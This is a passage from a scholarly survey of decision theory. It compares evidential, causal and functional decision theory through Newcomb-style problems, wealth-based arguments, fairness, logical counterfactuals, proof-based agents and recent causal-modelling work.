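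Causal decision theorists explain why one-boxers end up richer by what the agents were offered, a reply that Ahmed calls the "opportunity defence". Nearly all one-boxers chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller amount, while nearly all two-boxers chose between nothing and $1,000 and took the larger. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent creates in the long run, not the wealth it has.

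Wells illustrates the defence with a problem called Bluecomb. The boxes are those of Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer only because the observer favours blue eyes, and Blue wastes $1,000 every month by leaving the other box. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes here, because agents know the colour of their own eyes.

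Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan that looks for a neural property one-boxers tend to have. If so, he thinks one-boxers are rich for the same reason as Blue. A supporter of FDT can agree if the property is only a marker, like the smoking lesion, but not if the scan lets the predictor model the agent's reasoning. An evidentialist can distinguish Bluecomb from Newcomb's problem only by whether the correlation still holds once the agent knows about itself.

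*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) gives an example in which the opportunity defence is harder to accept. An electrical outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches it. If it predicts that she will touch it, it shocks her either way, slightly more if she doesn't touch it. If it predicts that she won't touch it, it doesn't shock her, and it plays a pleasant melody if she does touch it. Touching the outlet is better whatever it has predicted, so a CDT agent touches every outlet and gets a shock every time, while people who leave the outlets alone get none.

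In Elga's companion example, EDT's recommendation seems wrong. A device gave a visitor 20 shocks last week if it predicted that her host wouldn't shock her today. The host doesn't know what happened. An EDT host who wants to spare the visitor shocks her now, because doing so is evidence that she didn't get the 20 shocks. When the visitor tries to describe last week, the host refuses to listen, because either answer would make the shock pointless. Elga thinks the two examples have the same structure, so our intuitions must be wrong about at least one of them.

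Wells accepts some arguments from wealth. In a problem he calls Coin Toss, a box contains a $6,000 cheque if a fair coin landed heads and a $4,000 invoice if it landed tails. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Someone who takes it for free gains an average of $1,000, while someone who pays loses an average of $2,000. Both have the same chance of getting the cheque, so the one who pays is poorer because of a bad choice. To use wealth against EDT, a critic needs a problem in which agents also have equal opportunities but EDT and CDT recommend different acts.

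### Betting on baseball

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposed such a problem. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, Mary must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | gains $1 | loses $2 | gains $0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | loses $1 | gains $2 | loses $0.70 |

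Before she chooses, a predictor who perfectly foresees her bets and the results tells her whether she will win or lose. If she will win, betting on the Yankees gains $1 and betting on the Red Sox gains $2. If she will lose, betting on the Yankees loses $2 and betting on the Red Sox loses $1. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox either way, and she loses an average of 70 cents a game. A CDT agent who still gives the Yankees a 90% chance bets on them every time and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

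Like the termite letter, the predictor's announcement correlates Mary's bet with the result of the game, though the two were independent before it. Over 100 games, someone who always backs the Yankees is told about 90 times that she will win her bet, while someone who always backs the Red Sox is told this about 10 times. Among people who hear the same announcement, Red Sox bettors do $1 better per game than Yankees bettors, but over all the games they do $1.40 worse per game on average.

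Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells agrees that the example fails. EDT recommends the Red Sox only to people who have heard the announcement, and among them, Red Sox bettors do better. Arntzenius judges this advice by an average calculated before the announcement, when betting on the Red Sox looks worse.

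Ahmed and Price also argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on whether anyone can coherently believe in affecting the past. A difficulty arises if a bettor backs the Yankees when told she will win her bet and the Red Sox when told she will lose it. If the Red Sox are going to win the game, either announcement would be false. A perfect predictor can therefore make announcements only to people who don't bet this way.

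The CDT agent's winnings are doubtful too. Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that this agent has no beliefs about which bet it will make. Wells shows what happens if it has such beliefs. If the Yankees have probability p of winning, CDT values a Yankees bet at 3p − 2 and a Red Sox bet at 2 − 3p, so it recommends the Yankees only when p is above 2/3. Suppose a CDT agent hears that it will lose. If it confidently expects to back the Yankees, it must conclude that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. If it then confidently expects to back the Red Sox, it must conclude that the Yankees will win, so it prefers the Yankees again.

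Wells adds an option to pay a small fee, before the series begins, to silence the predictor. An EDT agent who foresees its later choices pays the fee and backs the Yankees. A CDT agent does the same, and the two end up equally well off.

### A fair coin and a signal light

Wells then combines Coin Toss with a predictor to produce a problem called Newcomb Coin Toss:

1. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts the $6,000 cheque in the box if it lands heads and the $4,000 invoice if it lands tails.
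2. A reliable predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.
3. The predictor turns a light on if the box contains the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free. She turns it off if the box contains the invoice and she expects the agent to buy it. In the other two cases, she tosses another fair coin to decide.
4. The agent either looks at the light for free or pays $2,000 to choose without seeing it.
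5. The agent buys the box or takes it for free.

Buying the box doesn't change what is in it, so it is always a waste of $3,000. But the light makes buying look like good news. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and 400 people of each kind look at the light:

| | People who buy the box | People who take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 100 cheques, no invoices | 200 cheques, 100 invoices |
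| Light off | 100 cheques, 200 invoices | no cheques, 100 invoices |
| Everyone | 200 cheques, 200 invoices | 200 cheques, 200 invoices |

EDT gives these values:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

EDT recommends buying whether the light is on or off, as long as the predictor is right more than about 96.8% of the time. Buyers find more cheques than non-buyers who see the same light, but no more overall, because buyers see the light off three times as often.

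An EDT agent who foresees this knows that if it looks, it will buy the box and lose an average of $2,000. If it pays the fee, it will take the box for free and lose an average of $1,000. So it pays the fee, and it would have paid up to $3,000 to avoid seeing the light.

A CDT agent has no reason to pay, because taking the box for free is $3,000 better than buying it, whatever probability the agent assigns to the cheque. The agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. An FDT agent does the same, since the coin toss doesn't depend on its decision procedure and buying the box less often can only save it money.

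Arntzenius had already objected to EDT for allowing this kind of reversal. He thinks a rational agent shouldn't be able to foresee that new evidence alone will change its preferences. The EDT agent wants to take the box for free, but knows it will want to buy it as soon as it sees the light, whatever the light shows. This can happen because the probability of a cheque given each purchase decision can rise or fall on average when the agent learns something. A CDT agent uses unconditional probabilities, whose expected future values should equal their present values. Arntzenius shows that it therefore avoids the reversal, provided it divides up the possible causal situations finely enough.

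### Did they have equal opportunities?

Wells holds that both agents had the same chance to make money, because a fair coin determined what was in the box before the predictor did anything. The predictor controlled only the light. EDT agents therefore get no better boxes than CDT agents, and on average they end up poorer by the $2,000 fee. In Optional Newcomb, EDT agents pay to avoid seeing inside the box but end up much richer than CDT agents, because the predictor usually fills the box for them.

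An evidentialist could blame EDT agents' losses on their inability to bind themselves. If an agent could commit at the start to looking and then taking the box for free, EDT would recommend making that commitment. Wells replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves either, yet they make money, so a shared inability can't explain the difference. An evidentialist might say that only EDT agents *need* to bind themselves, but this concedes that the explanation lies partly in EDT.

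Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents with the same opportunities. He derives four possible decision problems from the example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, the main complaint is that Wells isn't comparing like with like, because the agents have different evidence about what will happen if they look. When they decide whether to pay the fee, the EDT agent expects to follow EDT later and the CDT agent expects to follow CDT.

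The numbers support Ahmed on this point. A CDT agent who expected to become an EDT agent before seeing the light would also pay the $2,000, and an EDT agent who expected to become a CDT agent would look for free. Once the light is visible, the theories recommend different choices, but buyers average about $333 more than non-buyers who see the same light. If we consider each choice separately and compare only agents with the same information, EDT agents never do worse.

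Weatherson thinks this defence would also undermine the argument for one-boxing. Before choosing in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent expects an empty box and an EDT agent expects a full one, so they have different beliefs too. An evidentialist could reply by comparing agents who haven't yet decided. But the original argument appealed to the bank balances of people who follow each theory month after month. Wells is right on that comparison, because people who follow EDT throughout his problem lose money and people who follow CDT make money, even though the predictor gives neither group better boxes.

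This refutes an evidentialist who tells two-boxers to look at who ends up rich, unless that evidentialist can explain why the same test doesn't apply to Wells's problem. It doesn't refute one who never cared about long-run wealth and judges each choice only by its expected value given what the agent knows.

Ahmed also claims that CDT agents do worse than EDT agents in one case despite having the same opportunities. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that may qualify. Death has perfectly predicted whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. For $1, the agent can buy a random coin that even Death can't predict and use it to choose the city. That would give it a 50% chance of survival, worth $500,000. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it always thinks one of the cities already offers at least a 50% chance of survival.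 It therefore doesn't buy the coin, and it dies.

### Wealth depends on what we compare

Weatherson gives another problem in which EDT agents end up poorer, this time without a fee or a later choice. An agent sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "Up" or "Down". A predictor who has foreseen the agent's plan, but can't see the coin, hears this and guesses how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs are:

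| Coin and choice | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends saying "Up" after heads. After tails, an EDT agent reasons that if it says "Down", the predictor expected this and will correctly guess tails, so the agent gets 44. If it says "Up", the predictor expected "Up" however the coin landed and can only guess at random, so the agent gets an average of 34. Since 44 is more than 34, it says "Down". The predictor can then always tell how the coin landed, and the agent averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42.

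Causal decision theorists disagree about this choice. The version of CDT that Gallow defends recommends Up after tails. Someone who always says "Up" gives the predictor no information, and averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. Ahmed can't object that the agents had different beliefs, since after tails they all agree about what they would have done after heads.

If we replace the 400 with a positive number below 60, EDT agents become the richer group. But that number doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails, the only place where they disagree. Weatherson infers that an evidentialist can't coherently use long-run wealth to choose between theories, because under each theory the agent should consider only what can still happen. He doesn't conclude that EDT is wrong, and he leaves open whether proponents of theories like FDT, under which agents also consider what would have happened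 after a different observation, can use such arguments.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares testing a decision theory to running an experiment, in which a researcher has to choose what to vary and what to control. We might vary the act and hold fixed everything it can't cause, vary the act and let the prediction change too, or vary the whole decision theory. Greene favours the last option, because EDT's success in Newcomb's problem doesn't extend to the version with transparent boxes.

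Schwarz discusses the same difficulty in the blog post *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket, because the two groups didn't start with the same money. To compare choices fairly, we have to decide when two agents face the same choice. Schwarz holds fixed everything outside the agent's control, Ahmed holds fixed the agent's information, and supporters of FDT hold fixed only the rules of the problem. The richer choice then varies:

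| What we hold fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Wells's box, after the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the act can't cause | two boxes | two boxes | take it for free |
| What the agent knows | one box | two boxes | buy it |
| Only the rules | one box | one box | take it for free |

The rows match the recommendations of CDT, EDT and FDT. Schwarz concludes that arguments from wealth always beg the question, including when CDT agents win. This seems right if the aim is to convert someone who already accepts another theory. The comparison can still matter to someone who hasn't chosen a theory, or who is deciding which kind of agent to be before any predictor makes a prediction.

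### Fair problems

No theory can make its followers richest in every problem, because someone can always punish them for following it. In one of Schwarz's examples, a host offers CDT supporters a five-star menu and gives EDT supporters a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this isn't evidence for CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict themselves to fair problems, where only the agent's behaviour in that problem affects the outcome. That restriction excludes cases like this one, and also games that punish people for what they would do in some other problem, such as taking the $100 in the cosmic ray problem. They also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. Newcomb's problem counts as fair, but they would agree that a predictor who scanned an agent's brain and punished the agent for following CDT was being unfair.

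Wells's problem also seems fair by this definition. The predictor responds to whether the agent will buy the box, not to its reasons, and an EDT agent loses money despite having accurate beliefs. Supporters of FDT can therefore use wealth as an argument against both rivals, since CDT agents do worse in Newcomb's problem and EDT agents do worse in Wells's. Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than another theory.

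Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone makes a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original FDT agent always loses, whereas a CDT or EDT agent might win. The punishment depends only on what the agent does, so the informal definition seems to count the game as fair, even though the game is obviously biased against FDT. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with how a CDT agent would do if the copy were of the CDT agent instead. But they don't know how to find the matching problem in general, or whether there always is one. Until there is an agreed definition of fairness, supporters of any theory can dismiss a problem in which it loses as unfair.

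## Repairing or replacing conditional probability

Critics who call EDT's success accidental need a replacement that tracks logical dependence without someone specifying in advance which correlations matter. Some proposals keep conditional probability but change what the agent conditions on, or which probabilities it may use. Others, including FDT, replace conditioning with an intervention on the agent's decision procedure.

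### Making the probabilities equal

*Egan and Agents* keeps EDT's formula but changes some of the probabilities in it. The essay starts from two cases. In one, which Price devised, Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A pre-migraine state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, but the chocolate does no harm. In the other, from Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

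Most people think Coco should eat the chocolate and Paul shouldn't press the button. EDT gets Coco's case wrong, and CDT, at least in its simplest form, gets Paul's wrong, because he starts out nearly sure that he isn't a psychopath.

The essay proposes a test that uses a feature that matters to the agent and correlates with its act but doesn't causally depend on it. The agent assumes first that the feature is present and then that it is absent, and checks each time whether EDT's comparison of the acts makes sense. If Coco is in the pre-migraine state, he is in it whether or not he eats, so EDT overrates abstaining. If he isn't in it, EDT underrates eating. Coco doesn't know which is true, but he knows that EDT misleads him either way, because it treats the two acts as differing in a respect in which they are the same. Paul can't dismiss EDT so easily, because if he is a psychopath, EDT is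 right that pressing would kill him and that refraining wouldn't.

When EDT fails the test, the agent assigns the feature the same probability for every act, for that decision only. By default, this is the average of the original conditional probabilities. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 to Coco and a migraine is worth −10. He has a 90% chance of a migraine if he eats and a 20% chance if he abstains. Using the average of 55% for both acts, eating is worth 1 − 5.5 = −4.5 and abstaining is worth −5.5. He therefore eats, and he would eat whatever the shared probability was.

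For Paul, let a world without psychopaths be worth 10, his own death −100, and no change 0. Pressing then has these values:

| | Chance that Paul is a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: overall probability | 5% | 4.5 |
| EDT: probability given that he presses | 90% | −89 |
| Modified EDT: average of 90% (if he presses) and 1% (if he doesn't) | 45.5% | −40 |

Modified EDT gives the popular answer in both cases. An agent using it would also refuse to pay for the termite letter, take the $100 in the cosmic ray problem and keep its dollar in the torture case, because the termites, the ray and the kidnappers' coin don't causally depend on what it does. The contents of box B don't causally depend on what it does either, so in Newcomb's problem it would take both boxes. The average of 0.99 and 0.01 is 0.5, which makes one box worth $500,000 and both worth $501,000. The repair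 removes the logical dependence along with the misleading correlations. To keep the dependence, we could equalise the probabilities only for features that don't depend logically on the agent's procedure, but the agent would then have to know which features those are.

Averaging also makes the advice depend on how finely the agent divides its options. Suppose Paul distinguishes eleven ways of not pressing the button, such as walking away or sitting down, and his probability of being a psychopath is 1% given any one of them. The average falls to (0.9 + 11 × 0.01) / 12, or about 8.4%, and pressing is worth about 0.7, so he presses. Under the essay's proposal, Paul can give extra weight to the 90%, since underestimating that danger could kill him, but the essay doesn't specify how much.

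### Conditioning on the output of a procedure

Under logical EDT, the agent conditions on its decision procedure's output rather than on its physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a rule in a note as an evidential version of FDT. The agent needs probabilities for logical facts it hasn't worked out yet, like the sum on the two calculators.

Logical EDT may differ little from ordinary EDT. If an agent learns a model of the world from experience and then conditions on its own act, it will revise its beliefs about anything the act is evidence for, including the output of a twin's program. A designer would have to take extra steps to prevent this.

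Cases where logical EDT disagrees with a logical form of CDT are also hard to find. Under this form of CDT, the agent ignores correlations that come from whatever influenced its procedure's output. The two theories can disagree only if some logical fact influences both the agent's decision and something else that the decision shouldn't affect. Suppose a law of physics influences both the number of planets and whether creatures evolve to like chewing gum, and the agent is unsure of a mathematical fact about how probable this law was to begin with. Chewing gum might then seem to be evidence about the number of planets. But the law influences the decision only through the impulses that evolution produced. An agent that knows its own impulses already has this evidence, so by the tickle defence its decision gives it no further evidence about the planets.

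An agent might ignore the conclusion of its reasoning one time in ten and act on impulse instead. Its act is then evidence about its impulses, and perhaps about the planets. A supporter of logical EDT can reply that the agent should evaluate its possible conclusions instead of its acts, because its reasoning controls only the conclusion.

If this argument is right, the charge that evidential decision theory succeeds by accident matters less in practice. An agent with enough self-knowledge would be left only with correlations that come from causal or logical dependence, so following the correlations would lead to the same choices as following the dependence. But self-knowledge doesn't remove correlations that new evidence creates. Agents following either theory pay in response to the termite letter if they condition on it, but only logical EDT agents burn the $10 in logical XOR blackmail.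 So whether the theories ever disagree may depend on whether an agent could really prove that exactly one of two unrelated things will happen.

### The missing graph

Yudkowsky and Soares would like to define FDT's intervention directly, using an operator called "true" that would take any logical sentence and return the probabilities that would hold if the sentence were true. An agent could use it to work out how likely one mathematical conjecture would be if another were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so they give the agent a graph that already shows what depends on what.

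CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Levinstein and Soares also accept that a full version of the theory needs an account of logical counterfactuals and of how similar two algorithms are.

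Soares and Fallenstein explain why the graph is hard to draw. An accurate model of the world might describe molecules, and the agent would have to work out which collections of molecules carry out its own algorithm. The other player in a prisoner's dilemma might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or in code deliberately made hard to read.

Besides finding every exact copy of its algorithm, the agent must account for players whose choices only partly correlate with its own. Suppose the other player does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. With the payoffs Soares and Fallenstein use, cooperating should be worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. The agent gets these values only if its graph makes the other player's move depend partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. If the graph links only exact copies, the agent will treat the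 other player's move as independent of its own and defect. Many real cases are harder, because other people use rough models of the agent, or algorithms that resemble the agent's without referring to it.

A predictor may not model the agent at all. MacAskill imagines one who predicts by nationality, having noticed that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. An FDT agent who knows this should apparently take both boxes, even if the predictor is very accurate. A defender of FDT could accept that result. Alternatively, a story that many Scots hear as children might affect how they reason about boxes, so that if one Scot had reasoned differently, some of the others would have too. Without a way to construct the graph, nobody can say how strong that link is or whether it should change the agent's choice.

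### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a method that doesn't need a graph. The agent has a description of its own algorithm and of a program that computes the outcome from everything in the environment. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it goes through its policies and asks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves a statement of this form:

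*If my algorithm outputs this policy, the result is this outcome.*

It adopts the first policy for which there is a proof.

In retro blackmail, where the researcher has a copy of the agent's original program, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150. The agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to 0. It finds none for paying, because the researcher blackmails agents who pay. It finds one for refusing, because the researcher's copy would also refuse and she would then leave the agent alone. So the agent refuses. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copy is, because any proof about the outcome must include what the copy does.

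No real computer could always determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because their aim is to define the best choice, not to write a practical program. They are more worried about acts that the agent provably won't take. Their example is an algorithm called "const Low", which always outputs Low. The environment gives 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low.

Because const Low always outputs Low, arithmetic proves that it doesn't output Med. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so arithmetic also proves "if const Low outputs Med, the result is 3", and the same statement with 2 or 1 as the result. The method looks for ways to get 3 first. If it checks Med before High, it finds a proof and wrongly picks Med. If it checks High first, it gets the right answer, but only because of the order of the list. EDT leaves the value of an act with probability zero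 undefined, whereas this method can prove any value for an impossible act.

The method does better when it evaluates its own choices. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the method won't choose some policy. It could then prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, so the method would choose it after all, unless it had already found another policy that does. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, if arithmetic is consistent, the method finds the best policy whose outcome it can prove. But they still want to know what it means to ask what would happen if const Low "chose" High, and whether this makes any more sense than asking the same about a rock with "Low" written on it.

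Even an agent that reasons about itself can go wrong if it searches for proofs differently. In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses, an agent can take $5 or $10, and it takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the $5. That would make P true, because the agent would get $5, and the second half of P is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10.

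Löb's theorem in mathematical logic says that if you can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, you can prove the statement. So P is provable, and the agent takes the $5. As in the cosmic ray problem, a bad expectation is self-fulfilling. Uncertainty doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that is 95% sure it is in this problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it is.

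Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses it to show how programs that can read each other's code can cooperate safely. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so they do cooperate. The programs don't need to have the same code, so in this restricted setting they avoid the problem of recognising copies.

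Being able to prove what others will do isn't always an advantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows only that the proof-based agent is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent proves that the human will write 9, so it writes 1.

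The method also fails when the outcome depends on chance, because the agent may be unable to prove what any policy leads to. It would then need the expected utility conditional on its algorithm outputting each policy. But the algorithm can output only one policy, so the others have probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein admit that this could bring back EDT's problem.

### Four ways to suppose a different output

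*Operationalizing FDT* returns to the graph and examines what it means to intervene on a logical fact. There are two equivalent ways to define an intervention on a physical act. The agent can cut the links that run into the act and then condition on the act, or it can cut those links, forget anything it has observed about the act's effects, and then condition. Forgetting makes no difference because the effects are still in the future, so the agent can't have observed them.

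The extra step matters for a logical fact because the agent may already have observed an effect of its procedure's output, as the hitchhiker has on reaching the city. Cutting and forgetting are therefore separate choices, which gives four possible operators. EDT does neither, the post's version of FDT does both, a logical version of CDT only cuts, and a variant of EDT only forgets.

The post's author wants the hitchhiker to pay even if it hasn't committed in advance, so it has to forget. The author is less sure whether the agent should also cut. An agent that forgets but doesn't cut burns the $10 in logical XOR blackmail. It also seems more likely to cooperate with distant agents whose decisions merely correlate with its own, which the author finds appealing but could imagine rejecting.

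The agent still needs to know which links exist and which way they run. The post suggests working this out from which facts are independent of which others, as one can with ordinary causes. For example, the two coin tosses in the other room are independent until you hear the bell, which indicates that the arrows run from the coins to the bell. Probabilities for logical facts might similarly show that the box is full because the procedure outputs "one box", and not the other way round. The post has three proposals for applying this idea:

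- Use the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. But once the agent knows a fact, the fact has a probability of 1 and no longer correlates with anything, so the agent would need some way to recover its earlier uncertainty.
- Use a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them step by step. The agent could go back to a step at which the fact was still uncertain.
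- Compare the arguments for the two facts. If the shortest argument for both together is shorter than the two separate arguments combined, the facts are connected. This works even if the agent already knows both facts, and the arguments needn't be strict proofs.

A commenter objects that comparing arguments could detect only facts that support each other. Two events can also make each other less likely, but a proof of one fact never makes another fact harder to prove.

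Independence also doesn't always determine the direction of the arrows. If you know only that two facts are correlated, either could be the cause. The author expects that real graphs contain enough other facts to settle the direction. The post's current best guess at FDT starts with an intuitive sketch of the graph, checks it against the probabilities and revises it until they agree. The author admits that a proper version wouldn't need the intuitive sketch. With the current method, the person analysing the problem has to supply much of the knowledge of logical dependence that EDT was criticised for lacking.

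The post's rule against updating on observations also creates an awkward boundary, because agents may still update to some extent on logical arguments. An agent may use a sum it worked out in its head, but must treat a calculator's display as an observation. The author calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly".

### Supposing the impossible

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that we have no good models for supposing something impossible. Mathematicians do suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, such as that there is a largest prime, but they then accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If a procedure actually outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both boxes" would imply that box B is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. The const Low example shows that this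 can happen in a precisely defined theory.

Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities would remain coherent, since it would be certain of both basic arithmetic and something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear whether FDT, if it gave a different answer to one problem, would still give the same answers to others. If not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because a different act would be useful in another.

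Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how someone's prediction of its act would change, and people handle these fairly well. But the comparison with mathematicians works best while the agent doesn't know what its procedure will output. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent is almost certain that it will take one box, yet it must still suppose that its procedure outputs "both boxes".

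Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose something possible instead, such as being the kind of agent who takes both boxes. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Just as "the tallest person in the room" would refer to someone else if different people had come, "the agent's algorithm" can refer to whatever algorithm the agent would have had in the imagined situation. An agent could have used a different function, even though a particular function can't have a different output. Kocurek, who defends CDT, argues that FDT would still recommend one-boxing and smoking on this reading.

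The reading suits most people, since they don't know what algorithm they use. But the problem returns for an agent that is certain which algorithm it has and would stay certain whatever it supposed about the algorithm's output. An artificial agent with access to its own source code might be like this, and Kocurek notes that such agents originally motivated FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent imagines using a different function, and concluded that it didn't avoid the difficulty. The agent would also have to imagine its predictors behaving as if its actual function had given a different output. This seems natural if the predictor studied the agent, because she would then have studied a different function. But it seems less natural if the agent is playing against a twin on the other side of the universe who arrived at the same algorithm independently. If the agent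 had used a different algorithm, the twin would presumably still have used the old one. So the variant might fail in the cases that best distinguish logical dependence from a shared history.

Kocurek answers the worry about incoherent probabilities by distinguishing the agent's language from the theorist's. An agent might use "not" in an unusual sense and suppose something that sounds contradictory in its own terms. A theorist can still describe the agent's beliefs with ordinary probabilities, using "not" in the standard sense. Supposing something impossible is then like supposing that some of our words meant something else. This doesn't tell the agent which new meanings to consider, and Kocurek leaves open which account is best. Among other options, Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which dependences help them get the most utility. But we would then need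 to decide how to measure their success, and supporters of the three theories disagree about that.

Defenders of FDT also argue that CDT agents consider impossible situations. In an example from *Operationalizing FDT*, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a button. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one presses it, the agent loses $1. The copies must all do the same thing, so the agent can't actually lose the $1. But a CDT agent that expects the other copies not to press imagines being the only one that does, so it doesn't press. An FDT agent imagines all three pressing, so it presses and gets the $1,000.

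Schwarz denies that CDT requires anything impossible. A CDT agent that imagines taking one box can suppose that its decision function outputs "one box" and that the predictor made a mistake. A causal decision theorist could similarly say that if one copy had pressed the button, it would no longer have been an exact copy. That situation is possible, although the rules of the example don't allow it.

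### Causal models in 2026

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem as an example and says that EDT and CDT "both fail to capture the causal structure of the environment accurately". A causal decision theorist would reject this diagnosis, since CDT's graph correctly shows that the act has no influence on the box. The diagnosis is more plausible if "causal structure" includes the link between the agent's procedure and the prediction, which CDT treats as fixed and EDT doesn't represent.

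*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines EDT and CDT with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some unobserved factors. It also proposes personal decision theory, under which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. Sjölander compares the theories by imagining an intervention, perhaps through education or government policy, that makes a whole population follow one of them. Under certain assumptions, personal decision theory does best.

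Like Greene's preferred test, this varies the whole decision theory instead of a single act. In Newcomb's problem, the result would depend on whether the intervention came before or after the predictor predicted people's choices. If it came before, it would cause her to fill the boxes of people whose theory tells them to take only one box. Structural equations make such assumptions explicit, but they include a logical dependence only if someone already knows about it and writes it into the model.
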